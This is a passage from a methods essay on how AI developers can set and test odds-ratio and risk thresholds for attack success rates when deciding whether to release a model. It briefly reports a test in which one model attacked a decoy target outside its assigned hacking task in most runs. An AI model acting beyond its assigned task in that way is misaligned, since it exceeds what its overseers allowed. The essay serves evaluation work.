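Real prompts differ in difficulty, which can reverse the pattern. Suppose half the requests never succeed against either model, and each try at the other half has a 2% chance of success against the deployed model and 3% against the candidate. The average rates for a single try are still 1% and 1.5%, so the first row of the table would not change. But after 100 tries the rates are 43.4% and 47.6%, an odds ratio of 1.19, and after 1,000 tries both are 50%, an odds ratio of 1. An evaluator who measured only single tries could not tell whether the odds ratio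 at 1,000 tries was 158 or 1. Evaluators who care about persistent attackers need to test with the larger budget, or at least repeat each request often enough to estimate how much the requests differ.

### Why pooled odds ratios can mislead

Differences between requests also affect the odds ratio when the attacker has only one try. Suppose that a test covers two categories of harm in equal numbers, and that the odds of success are exactly twice as high on the candidate in both:

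| Category | Deployed model | Candidate | Risk difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | 5.0% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 2.00 |
| Poorly defended | 80.0% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 2.00 |
| Both together | 42.5% | 49.2% | 6.7 | 1.31 |

With a limit of 1.5, the developer would hold the candidate back based on either category alone but release it based on the two combined. More data would not remove this discrepancy, because the pooled odds ratio would still be 1.31 with unlimited attacks. Different mixes of requests do not explain it either, since both models face the same mix.

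Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. It arises because the formula that converts an odds ratio into a risk is curved. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the average baseline of 42.5% to 59.6%, but converting each category separately and then averaging gives only 49.2%, because the poorly defended category is already near the top of the scale, where doubling the odds adds little. The formulas for risk differences and risk ratios are straight lines, so averaging before or after the conversion gives the same result. The overall risk difference of 6.7 percentage points, for example, is the average of 4.5 and 8.9.

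The gap can be much wider. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, construct a perfectly randomized trial in which the treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10. Patients' baseline rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the pooled odds ratio is about 1.6. The 10 is a *conditional* odds ratio, measured within groups of similar cases, and the 1.6 is a *marginal* odds ratio, measured across the whole population. Daniel and colleagues stress that these are different quantities, rather than better and worse estimates of the same one.

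How much this matters depends on how common the event is. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) works through a study in which 22.5% of people fall ill. The pooled odds ratio is 2.43 and the adjusted one is 2.50, a trivial gap. Pearce notes that the problem practically disappears for rare diseases. If the baselines in the two categories of harm were 0.1% and 2%, the pooled odds ratio would be 1.98.

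But the event has to be rare in every group, and successful attacks often don't meet this condition. Suppose that 95% of requests have a baseline attack success rate of 0.1% and the other 5% have a rate of 80%. Only 4.1% of attacks succeed overall, so success looks rare. If the candidate doubles the odds for every request, the pooled odds ratio is only 1.14. Nearly all the successes come from the few requests that the deployed model already handles badly, so the pooled ratio barely reflects the doubling of risk for the rest.

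### Odds ratios from a mixed model

Most published odds ratios for attacks come from a regression, so they are conditional on whatever else the regression includes. For example, the study of four AI models by Ford and colleagues used a mixed model, a regression with separate adjustments for prompts and raters. Half the raters judged responses in English and half in Spanish.

An attack counted as successful if a rater found the response at least mildly harmful. By this measure, the odds ratio between Pixtral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 11.6, about twice the unadjusted figure of 5.5. The two figures differ because 11.6 compares the models on the same prompt with the same rater, while 5.5 compares them across all prompts and raters.

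The gap is wide because the prompts differ so much. The standard deviation of the prompt adjustments is 1.74 on the log odds scale, so the odds of success for a prompt one standard deviation above the average are 5.7 times those for an average prompt. If an average prompt succeeds 10% of the time, prompts one standard deviation below and above the average succeed 2% and 39% of the time. A common approximation converts a conditional odds ratio into a marginal one by dividing its logarithm by √(1 + 0.346 × variance). Using the variance between prompts, this formula converts 11.6 to 5.5, so differences between prompts alone could account for the whole gap.

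By the same approximation, a conditional odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a marginal one of about 1.33 when prompts vary this much. A developer who chose a limit of 1.5 based on overall success rates, then compared it with the conditional odds ratio from a mixed model, would be applying a stricter limit than intended.

An odds ratio from a regression may also refer to one particular condition or to an average over several. In the main text, Ford and colleagues report that role-play attacks had 3.14 times the odds of success of attacks that add noise or distractions to the prompt. That figure is for English, and the average over both languages is 2.16. The odds ratio for Spanish alone is 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.9, so role-play may have no advantage in Spanish.

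An overall odds ratio can point in the wrong direction for one of the groups it averages over. The overall odds ratio between Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni is 1.7, which makes Pixtral Large the more vulnerable model. But the odds ratio is 3.7 in English and 0.78 in Spanish, so Qwen Omni is more vulnerable in Spanish. The effect itself differs between the languages, and the raw success rates show the same reversal, so non-collapsibility is not the reason. A developer who serves users in both languages needs a separate comparison for each.

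### When to use an odds ratio, a risk difference or a ceiling

It makes sense to set the threshold as an odds ratio when success rates in the test will differ from those in real use. They often do, because evaluators tend to pick difficult requests. OpenAI built several of its test sets from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A five-point difference on such a set is a poor guide to the difference in real use, but the odds ratio might carry over. The developer should state the attempt budget and whether the threshold applies to the odds ratio within categories or overall.

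Odds ratios work badly when the baseline is at or near zero. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models had to solve very hard hacking exercises with a decoy target planted outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. If a successor were compared with Astra, a single attack by the successor would make the observed odds ratio infinite.

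A risk difference is better when the test resembles real use and the harm adds up, as it does with many small frauds, because it can be converted directly into an expected number of extra incidents. The two forms of threshold are equivalent only at the baseline the developer assumed. At a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 1.5 is an increase of 2.3 percentage points. If the baseline is actually 10%, the same odds ratio allows an increase of 4.3 points, while a limit of 2.3 points corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.26. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which form is binding.

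Neither form is enough if the deployed model is already too vulnerable to attack, or if a single success could be disastrous. In those cases, the candidate's attack success rate also needs an absolute ceiling. A ceiling also prevents a gradual decline over successive releases. If each new model has 1.4 times the odds of the one before, every release stays below a limit of 1.5, but five releases raise a 1% success rate to 5.2%.

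A developer can combine the two rules, for example by holding a candidate back if the odds ratio reaches 1.5 or the success rate exceeds 2%. The odds ratio is the stricter rule when the baseline success rate is below about 1.3%, and the 2% ceiling is stricter above that. Both rules need an attempt budget.

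## How to choose the minimum meaningful odds ratio

The limits of 1.5 and 2% in the examples so far were arbitrary. A developer can derive its own limit by asking how much extra harm would cancel the benefit of the release:

1. Name the decision. Here it is whether to replace the deployed model with a candidate that would bring benefits worth $1 million a year.
2. State the tolerable extra harm in absolute terms. If each successful attack causes an average loss of $500, then 2,000 extra successes a year would cancel the benefit.
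3. Divide by the number of attacks expected. With 100,000 attacks a year, 2,000 extra successes are a rise of 2 percentage points.
4. Add this rise to the baseline rate. If 5% of attacks succeed against the deployed model, the candidate breaks even at 7%.
5. Convert the two rates to an odds ratio, which here is 1.43.

With p for the baseline rate and d for the tolerable rise, the calculation is

d = benefit / (attacks × loss per success)

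minimum meaningful odds ratio = [(p + d) / (1 − p − d)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Because the odds ratio for a 2-point rise depends on the baseline, so does the limit:

| Baseline rate | Break-even rate | Minimum meaningful odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3.06 |
| 5% | 7% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 22% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 52% | 1.08 |

Each row allows the same 2,000 extra successes. If a developer with a 20% baseline copied the limit of 3.06 from a company with a 1% baseline, it would accept a rise to 43%, which would cost almost $12 million a year.

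### The figures behind the calculation

The loss per success is usually the least certain figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At a 5% baseline:

| Loss per success | Tolerable rise (points) | Minimum meaningful odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 4 | 1.88 |
| $500 | 2 | 1.43 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 1.21 |
| $5,000 | 0.2 | 1.04 |

Ten times as many attacks would have the same effect as ten times the loss. Any limit implies a loss per successful attack, so a developer that finds this too uncertain can't avoid the problem by picking a round number. In this example, a limit of 1.5 is right only if a successful attack costs about $430. Working backwards like this is a useful check on a limit proposed on other grounds.

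The loss should include harm to people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own refunds and legal costs would get a more lenient limit, and its users would bear the uncounted harm. But the loss should include only the harm that the attack adds. If a fraudster could get the same text from a freely available model, a successful attack on this one adds less harm than the fraud causes in total.

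The developer must count attacks in step 3 in the same unit as in the test. If the test allows 15 tries per request, the developer needs to estimate how many requests attackers will pursue for up to 15 tries. That number may also depend on the model, since a weaker model can attract more attackers. Suppose the candidate would face 120,000 attacks a year instead of 100,000. The tolerable total is still 7,000 successes, the 5,000 against the deployed model plus 2,000 more, but that is now 5.8% of attacks, so the minimum meaningful odds ratio falls from 1.43 to 1.18.

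### If the baseline is not the one assumed

Suppose the developer assumes a baseline of 5%, sets the limit at 1.43, and then finds that 20% of the test attacks succeed against the deployed model. The right response depends on why the assumption was wrong.

The test attacks may be harder to resist than those in real use, where the rate is still 5%. The limit of 1.43 then remains right, provided that the odds ratio is about the same in both settings. But if real attackers also succeed 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.43 would allow a rise to 26.3%, costing about $3.2 million a year for a benefit of $1 million, and the developer should lower the limit to 1.13. If the real baseline were 1%, a limit of 1.43 would be too strict. It would block any candidate with an attack success rate above 1.42%, although the release would be worthwhile up to 3%.

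The developer should therefore record the tolerable rise and the formula before the experiment, along with the evidence it will use for the real baseline. If it records only "1.43" and the real baseline differs from the one it assumed, it will have to either keep a limit that no longer fits or invent a new one after seeing the results.

Recalculating the limit from the measured baseline also has a drawback, because the limit then varies by chance. If 5 of 100 attacks on the deployed model succeed, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and the corresponding odds ratio limits run from 1.97 down to 1.21. If 250 of 5,000 attacks succeed, the limits run only from 1.48 down to 1.38. If the test attacks resemble real ones, the developer can avoid this problem by applying the 2-point limit directly to the risk difference.

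### What medicine offers

Medical researchers faced this problem when they began to measure health with questionnaires, because nobody knew how many points of improvement mattered. *Measurement of health status* (Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt, 1989) proposed the minimal clinically important difference, which is the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment if side effects and cost were no obstacle. The study compared changes in the scores of patients with heart and lung disease with the patients' own judgements of whether they had improved, and arrived at about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. Many researchers now call this the minimal important difference.

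Methods that use a second, more meaningful measure in this way are called anchor-based. *Using anchor-based methods to determine the smallest effect size of interest* (Anvari and Lakens, 2021) brought them to psychology. In its example, people fill in a questionnaire about their emotions twice and then say whether they feel different. The average change in score among those who feel a little different estimates the smallest change that people notice.

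This approach does not transfer directly to attacks. Users would not notice the attack success rate rising from 5% to 7%, and a user who suffers a fraud cannot tell whether the old model would have prevented it. A developer could use a different anchor, such as fraud reports or emergency fixes after earlier releases, and find the smallest rise in the measured attack success rate that came with a noticeable increase in those reports or fixes. Few developers have enough comparable releases to do this well.

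Distribution-based methods use the spread of the scores instead. A common rule treats half a standard deviation as the smallest important difference. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% success rate, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 21.8 percentage points, so under the rule any rise of less than 10.9 points would be unimportant. In the example, a rise of that size would cost $5.4 million a year. The rule, like the conventional labels for odds ratios, is not based on the consequences of a difference.

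Expert panels are more useful. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until they roughly agree. A developer could use this method to ask fraud investigators for the loss per success. Asking them for an odds ratio would be less informative because few people can judge one directly.

The most detailed advice is in the *DELTA2 guidance* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), written for researchers who must state a target difference when planning the size of a trial. The guidance distinguishes whether a difference is important to patients or other interested groups from whether it is realistic given earlier evidence. Only the first question is relevant to the minimum meaningful odds ratio. A developer may expect its candidate to be 1 point worse, but that forecast does not show how much worse would be acceptable. One method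 the guidance covers, from health economics, weighs the value of a health gain against the cost of the treatment, much as the five steps weigh the benefit of a release against the losses from attacks.

Drug regulators have a further rule for non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. The largest acceptable loss is called the margin. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers first estimate, conservatively, how much better the established drug is than no treatment. They then choose a margin smaller than this effect, often half of it, so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile part of the benefit.

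The first step transfers well to AI evaluations. Suppose a filter reduces the attack success rate from 7% to 5%, and a developer wants to replace it with a cheaper one. A margin of 2 percentage points equals the filter's entire effect, so a replacement that did nothing would sit exactly at the margin. The developer might reasonably decide that saving $1 million justifies having no filter, but it could not claim that the new filter works. The convention of keeping half the effect transfers badly. If safeguards reduce the rate from 60% to 5%, half of their effect is 27.5 points, so the margin would allow replacements with an attack success rate of up to 32.5%.

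*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a detection model, defends its margin of 2 percentage points as tighter than the margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points used in three clinical trials. But researchers chose each of those margins for the outcome their trial measured. The trial with the 3.5-point margin counted recurrent blood clots and deaths, and the one with the 12-point margin counted HIV patients whose virus was under control. Whether 2 points is strict for a detector depends on how often people use it and how much harm each error does.

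### Why the sample size cannot set the threshold

A developer that can run only 100 attacks per model may be tempted to define the smallest difference that matters as the smallest one it can detect. Medical statisticians know this habit well, and Schulz and Grimes (2005) named it the "sample size samba" in *Sample size calculations in randomised trials*.

At a baseline of 5%, an experiment with 100 attacks per model has 80% power only for rises of about 12 points or more. If the developer set its threshold there to save money on testing, it would tolerate losses of $6 million a year.

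*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the smallest difference that matters from the smallest difference an evaluation can detect. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, and developers often claim that it leaves accuracy unchanged. The audit registered a margin of 2 percentage points, calculated the smallest difference that each evaluation could have detected, and reported the ratio of that difference to the margin. A ratio above 1 means that the evaluation was too small to detect a drop in accuracy equal to the margin with the stated power. The audit also varied the margin and marked any verdict that changed as margin-sensitive. Developers could vary their loss estimates in the same way. If a candidate passes at an estimated loss of $250 per successful attack but fails at $1,000, refining the estimate may be more useful than running more attacks.

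A related mistake is to take the threshold from the results. Some margin will always be just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, reports such margins as "exclusion bounds", which show which effects the data rule out, without claiming that smaller effects are negligible. In one replication with 33 cases, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations. The paper describes this as too wide to be a defensible threshold and reports the result as inconclusive.

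### How recent AI studies justified their margins

The four AI studies below, all from 2026, each set a margin for an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. None concerns attacks, but evaluators of attacks might choose a margin for the same reasons.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten AI systems' answers to 62 questions. The raters compared each answer with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a deviation between 0% and 100%. Two systems did much better than the other eight, with a gap between the two groups of 30 to 48 percentage points across subject areas. The researchers set the margin at 5 points because a difference that small, about a tenth of the gap, would be negligible for choosing a system.

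The paper's own results do not fully support that range. The gap was 19.2 points for professional knowledge, and the published table implies about 28 for safety. Even if the range were right, the reasoning would be weak, because a large difference elsewhere does not make a small one harmless. If some models on the market had attack success rates of 50%, a rise from 5% to 10% would be small next to the 45-point gap but would still double the number of successful attacks. Aledhari and colleagues did at least report results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which readers with other standards can use.

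Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, tested whether a small language model was equivalent to a larger one at adjusting a loudspeaker's sound to a listener's request. Eleven people rated the results for 30 requests on a five-point scale. The researchers used an equivalence margin of 0.25 points and defended it as stricter than the half-standard-deviation rule, which would have allowed 0.44. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. Because this interval lies within the margin, the models passed the equivalence test, but they would have failed it with a margin of 0.2.

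A margin of 0.2 would have been easy to defend. On the scale that Aledhari and colleagues used, 5 percentage points are exactly 0.2 of a rating point. Neither team asked raters what difference they would notice or care about, although an anchor-based method would work here. Stylianou and colleagues could have asked listeners whether the two versions sounded equally good and used the answers to set the margin.

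*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's errors. It tests whether a simple probe does as well as a more complex one, with a margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale, twice the 0.015 tolerance it used for variation between a model's best layers. A tolerance like this is a good guide to which differences the method cannot reliably distinguish, but not to how many missed errors would matter to someone relying on the probe. The choice of margin matters here because, in a separate comparison, a more carefully tuned complex probe beat the simple one by more than 0.03 on six of the seven models with a usable signal.

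Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested whether AI agents fix more software problems if they plan first. They set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points before the analysis, so they couldn't have fitted it to the result. But according to the paper's appendix, the archived materials contain no rationale for the margin based on costs or power. Under a tight limit on computation, planning lowered the success rate by about 10 points, almost exactly the margin, and the equivalence test failed (p = 0.50). The margin doesn't help readers judge whether a loss of that size is serious.

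All four margins would have been more informative with one more sentence stating what someone would do differently if the difference were larger.

### Thresholds for biological uplift

AI laboratories have set explicit thresholds for one severe risk, that a model might help people make biological weapons. They measure "uplift", which is how much the model's help improves people's performance on a relevant task.

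OpenAI ran an early study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that researchers still had to work out what performance thresholds would indicate a meaningful increase in risk. Without such a threshold, even a significant result would have been hard to act on.

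*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic's safety report for those models, gives thresholds for a similar trial. Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add very significant risk. It derived these thresholds in much the same way as the five steps, using a range of assumptions about how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they were to succeed and how much damage they would do. It stressed that many of these inputs were highly uncertain.

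In the trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections as a precaution, saying it could not rule out the need for them.

Like any risk ratio, a threshold in this form means different things at different baselines. With a control score of 25%, a 2.8-fold uplift gives a score of 70%, but a 5-fold uplift would give 125%, which is impossible. If the scores were probabilities of success, a ratio of 2.8 would be an odds ratio of 2.9 from a baseline of 1% and 7.0 from a baseline of 25%. But the scores are not probabilities of success, and a plan that scores twice as high on a grader's checklist may be much more than twice as likely to work, or no more likely if it still lacks an essential step. Because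 the threat models describe attacks, the conversion from scores to attacks needs a separate justification.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

The minimum meaningful odds ratio can differ between buying a safeguard and withholding a release, because the two decisions have different costs. Suppose that a new filter would cost $200,000 a year, including the inconvenience to users whose harmless requests it blocks. If each successful attempt costs $500, the filter has to prevent 400 successes a year to break even. With 100,000 attempts a year, that means lowering the success rate from 5% to 4.6%, an odds ratio of 0.92. The developer would thus buy the filter for an improvement of 0.4 percentage points, but would still release a candidate that was up to 2 points worse.

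If the filter cost $3 million a year, no improvement would be large enough to justify it, because all successful attacks together cost $2.5 million at the 5% baseline.

A developer that needs limits in both directions should calculate each one from the harm a change in that direction would do. Even if a rise and a fall of the same number of percentage points are equally harmful, their odds ratios are not inverses of each other. From a baseline of 5%, a 2-point rise has an odds ratio of 1.43 and a 2-point fall has an odds ratio of 0.59. Inverting 1.43 gives 0.70, which corresponds to a fall of only 1.45 points.

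This method works poorly when the potential harm is severe. If a successful attack could cause a loss of $1 billion and attackers made 100 serious attempts a year, the tolerable rise in the attack success rate for a release worth $1 million would be 0.001 percentage points. At a 5% baseline, that is an odds ratio of 1.0002, which no practical evaluation could distinguish from 1. The baseline alone would imply an expected loss of $5 billion a year, and comparing the candidate with the deployed model would not address that larger risk.

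A developer in this position needs an absolute ceiling on the attack success rate, which it can derive from the number of successes it would accept. If it faces 1,000 serious attempts a year and accepts at most one expected success per century, the ceiling is 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this ceiling, the developer would need about 300,000 independent attacks, even if none succeeded. It will probably also have to rely on other protections, such as screening who gets access to the model.

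### Drift across releases

The derivation from losses also puts a price on the gradual decline that a limit on each release allows. Suppose that every new model has odds of success 1.43 times those of the model before it, and that each release is worth $1 million a year:

| Release | Attack success rate | Rise (points) | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 7.0% | 2.0 | $1.0 million |
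| 2 | 9.7% | 2.7 | $1.4 million |
| 3 | 13.3% | 3.6 | $1.8 million |
| 4 | 18.0% | 4.7 | $2.4 million |
| 5 | 23.9% | 5.9 | $2.9 million |

After five releases, nearly a quarter of attacks succeed, partly because the developer kept the limit of 1.43 after the baseline had changed. Only the first release breaks even, and the five together add $9.5 million in losses for $5 million in benefits. If the developer had recalculated the limit each time, the losses would have equalled the benefits, but the attack success rate would still have tripled to 15% without the developer ever deciding to accept an increase that large.

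Researchers who run non-inferiority trials call a similar problem "biocreep". Each new drug can be slightly worse than the one it replaces and then become the standard for the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also warns that its exclusion bounds do not limit how far small effects can build up over repeated generations.

A developer can limit the total increase across releases by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model as well as with the current one. If the original model is the reference and the limit is an odds ratio of 1.43, no later model may exceed 7%. That may be too strict when later releases bring benefits of their own, since two releases worth $1 million each would justify a rise of 4 points. In that case the developer can raise the cumulative limit, but it has to do so openly.

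The developer needs to test the reference model with the same attacks as the candidate. Attack techniques improve, so an attack success rate of 5% measured two years ago might be 15% with current methods. The developer therefore has to keep the old model available and rerun it for each comparison. It should also replace the reference when a release is clearly safer. If a release lowers the rate to 3%, comparing later candidates with the original model would let the rate rise to 7%.

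### Two objections

In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), Funder and Ozer argue that researchers dismiss small effects too easily because they think about single events. For example, they cite the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated that a baseball player's batting skill explains about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a single turn at bat succeeds, yet that skill decides games over a season of several hundred turns. By the same argument, a minimum meaningful odds ratio might lead developers to ignore small weaknesses that add up over millions of attacks.

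This is a good objection to a conventional limit such as 1.5, but deriving the limit from losses already accounts for scale because the formula includes the number of attacks. With 10 million attacks a year instead of 100,000, the tolerable rise shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.02, and the minimum meaningful odds ratio at a 5% baseline falls to 1.004. The argument also assumes that effects accumulate. If a company blocks an account after its first successful fraud, the same attacker can't succeed again, so multiplying by the number of attempts would overstate the harm.

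The second objection is that a developer who knows the losses does not need a significance test. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that health services should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Waiting for significance means giving patients the treatment that looks worse in the meantime. Uncertainty matters only in deciding whether more research is worth its cost. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, similarly proposed judging a trial's sample size by the largest expected loss from wrong choices rather than by power, and found that much smaller trials would often be enough.

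Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks on each model, and 50 succeed against the deployed model and 60 against the candidate. The best estimate is that the attack success rate rises by 1 percentage point, which would cost $500,000 a year, so releasing the candidate has an expected net benefit of $500,000. But the 95% interval for the rise runs from −1.0 to 3.0 points, so a developer that insisted on showing that the rise is below 2 points would hold the candidate back and forgo that expected benefit.

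More testing would not be worth much either. If the developer has no other information, there is about a 16% chance that the true rise exceeds 2 points. Summing the excess cost of each possible rise above 2 points, weighted by its probability, gives about $44,000, which is the most that perfect information would be worth for one year of use. Manski and Tetenov judge a sample size by the largest expected loss from wrong decisions across all possible true rises, and by that standard 1,000 attacks per model seem reasonable. If the developer releases whenever the observed rise is below 2 points, that largest expected loss is about $90,000 a year.

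The objection still leaves a threshold. A developer who releases a model whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss will release it whenever the expected rise is below benefit / (attacks × loss per success), which is 2 points, the same limit as before. The two rules differ in how strong the evidence must be. On Claxton's view, only the best estimate must be below the limit, while the stricter rule requires nearly the whole confidence interval to be below it.

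The calculation leaves out several reasons to prefer the stricter rule. The $500 loss per success is an estimate, and if the true loss is above $1,000, even a 1-point rise costs more than the release brings. The developer also collects much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the losses, unlike a health service, which weighs costs and benefits for the same population. A developer that weighs them only after seeing the results can adjust the loss estimate until the release looks worthwhile. Finally, some releases can't be reversed. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it if fraud rises, so it has less reason to demand strong evidence than one that publishes the model's weights for anyone to copy.

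## Tests that compare a result with the threshold

The stricter release rule, under which nearly the whole confidence interval must lie below the limit, is itself a significance test. It differs from the usual test only in its null hypothesis, which is set at the minimum meaningful odds ratio, or margin, instead of at 1. With a margin of 1.5, a developer can run three such tests:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a successful test shows |
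|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effect | The odds ratio is 1.5 or less | The candidate is worse by more than the margin |
| Non-inferiority | The odds ratio is 1.5 or more | The candidate is not worse by as much as the margin |
| Equivalence | The odds ratio is 1.5 or more, or 0.67 or less | The difference is smaller than the margin in both directions |

The minimum-effect test puts Hodges and Lehmann's 1954 argument into practice. The psychologists Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors developed versions for common research designs in psychology in 1999. The null hypothesis in these tests might be that a treatment explains no more than 1% of the variation in an outcome.

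Equivalence tests come from pharmacology, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann described the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests. The first test is used to reject every effect at or below the lower bound, and the second to reject every effect at or above the upper bound. Showing equivalence requires both rejections. The true effect cannot be beyond both bounds at once, so each test can use the full 5% error rate without a correction for running two.

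*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) introduced the procedure to psychologists, who often treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. One example is a replication of a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. In the replication, the two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With bounds of 0.384 points in either direction, the two tests gave p = 0.001 and p = 0.004, so the data ruled out a difference that large.

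Lakens suggests that psychologists set the bounds at the smallest effect they have enough power to detect if they have no better basis for choosing them. A developer who can estimate losses can base the bounds on those estimates, which is better than basing them on power.

A non-inferiority test checks only the upper limit of an equivalence test. It suits a release decision because a developer wouldn't hold back a candidate for being much safer than the deployed model. An equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction is a problem. For example, if a developer replaces an expensive judge with a cheaper one, the new judge should flag about as many successful attacks as the old one.

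### The test statistic and the matching interval

All three tests use the same statistic:

z = [log(observed odds ratio) − log(margin)] / standard error of log(odds ratio)

If the margin is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the test becomes the ordinary test of no difference. At the 5% level, a minimum-effect test succeeds if z is above 1.645, and a non-inferiority test succeeds if z is below −1.645. An equivalence test succeeds if z is below −1.645 and the statistic calculated with the lower bound, 1/1.5 (about 0.67), is above 1.645.

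For 300 successes against the candidate and 250 against the deployed model, in 5,000 attacks each, the logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.193 and its standard error is 0.088. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so

z = (0.193 − 0.405) / 0.088 = −2.41

The one-sided p-value is 0.008, which means that if the true odds ratio were 1.5, fewer than one evaluation in a hundred would give a result at least this far below the margin. The non-inferiority test therefore succeeds. The test statistic against the lower bound is 6.79, so the equivalence test succeeds too.

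A 90% confidence interval gives the same verdicts as one-sided tests at the 5% level, because it leaves out 5% on each side. A non-inferiority test succeeds if the whole interval is below 1.5, and a minimum-effect test succeeds if the whole interval is above 1.5. An equivalence test succeeds if the whole interval is between 0.67 and 1.5.

Reading a 95% interval in the same way is stricter, because it allows an error rate of only 2.5% on each side. Drug regulators usually require this for non-inferiority. The choice occasionally changes the conclusion. If 315 attacks instead of 300 had succeeded against the candidate, the upper end of the interval would have been 1.47 at 90% and 1.52 at 95%. The developer should therefore choose the error rate along with the margin.

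### Four results against a margin of 1.5

| Successes (deployed, candidate) | Attacks per model | Odds ratio | 90% interval | 95% interval | z against 1.5 | Decision supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 300 | 5,000 | 1.21 | 1.05 to 1.40 | 1.02 to 1.44 | −2.41 | Release |
| 25, 30 | 500 | 1.21 | 0.77 to 1.92 | 0.70 to 2.09 | −0.76 | None without more data |
| 10, 21 | 100 | 2.39 | 1.21 to 4.73 | 1.06 to 5.39 | 1.13 | None without more data |
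| 100, 190 | 1,000 | 2.11 | 1.70 to 2.63 | 1.63 to 2.74 | 2.58 | Hold back |

In the first row, the candidate is significantly worse than the deployed model (p = 0.028), and the data also show that the difference is smaller than the margin. These conclusions are compatible. The candidate is probably a little more vulnerable, but not by enough to change the decision.

The second row has the same odds ratio from a tenth of the data. The ordinary test gives p = 0.49, and the interval is wide enough that the candidate could be safer or could have twice the odds of a successful attack. Many readers would still report this result as "no difference between the models". The one-sided p-value against the margin is 0.22, so the developer has not shown that the candidate is acceptable.

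The third row has the largest observed odds ratio in the table, and the difference is significant (p = 0.035), but the data do not show that the true odds ratio exceeds 1.5 (one-sided p = 0.13). With 10 successes against the deployed model, a minimum-effect test would pass only if at least 25 of the 100 attacks on the candidate succeeded. The fourth row has a smaller odds ratio but ten times as many attacks, and its interval lies entirely above the margin (p = 0.005).

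Under a rule based on ordinary significance, the developer would hold back the candidates in the first, third and fourth rows and release the one in the second. It would therefore hold back the only candidate shown to be acceptable and release one it knows little about.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

The results in the second and third rows are inconclusive, so whether the developer releases those candidates depends on which test its release rule uses. It would release both if the rule blocks release only when a minimum-effect test shows harm, but neither if the rule requires a successful non-inferiority test.

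Claxton's rule of following the best estimate falls between the two. Suppose the candidate's true odds ratio is exactly 1.5. The developer would release it about 95% of the time if someone had to prove harm, 50% of the time if it followed the best estimate, and 5% of the time if it had to prove non-inferiority. These figures are about the same for any reasonably large sample, but for other candidates the number of attacks matters a great deal. With a baseline rate of 10%, the approximate chances of release are:

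| Rule | Equally vulnerable candidate, 100 attacks | Odds ratio of 2.25, 100 attacks | Equally vulnerable candidate, 1,000 attacks | Odds ratio of 2.25, 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless shown to exceed 1.5 | 99% | 75% | Over 99% | 8% |
| Release if the estimate is below 1.5 | 80% | 17% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Release only if shown to be below 1.5 | 20% | Under 1% | 86% | Under 1% |

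Here, an odds ratio of 2.25 means the attack success rate doubles from 10% to 20%. With 100 attacks per model, a developer who releases a model unless a test proves harm would release such a candidate three times out of four. Running fewer attacks would make release more likely, and running none would guarantee it, so this rule gives the developer an incentive to test less.

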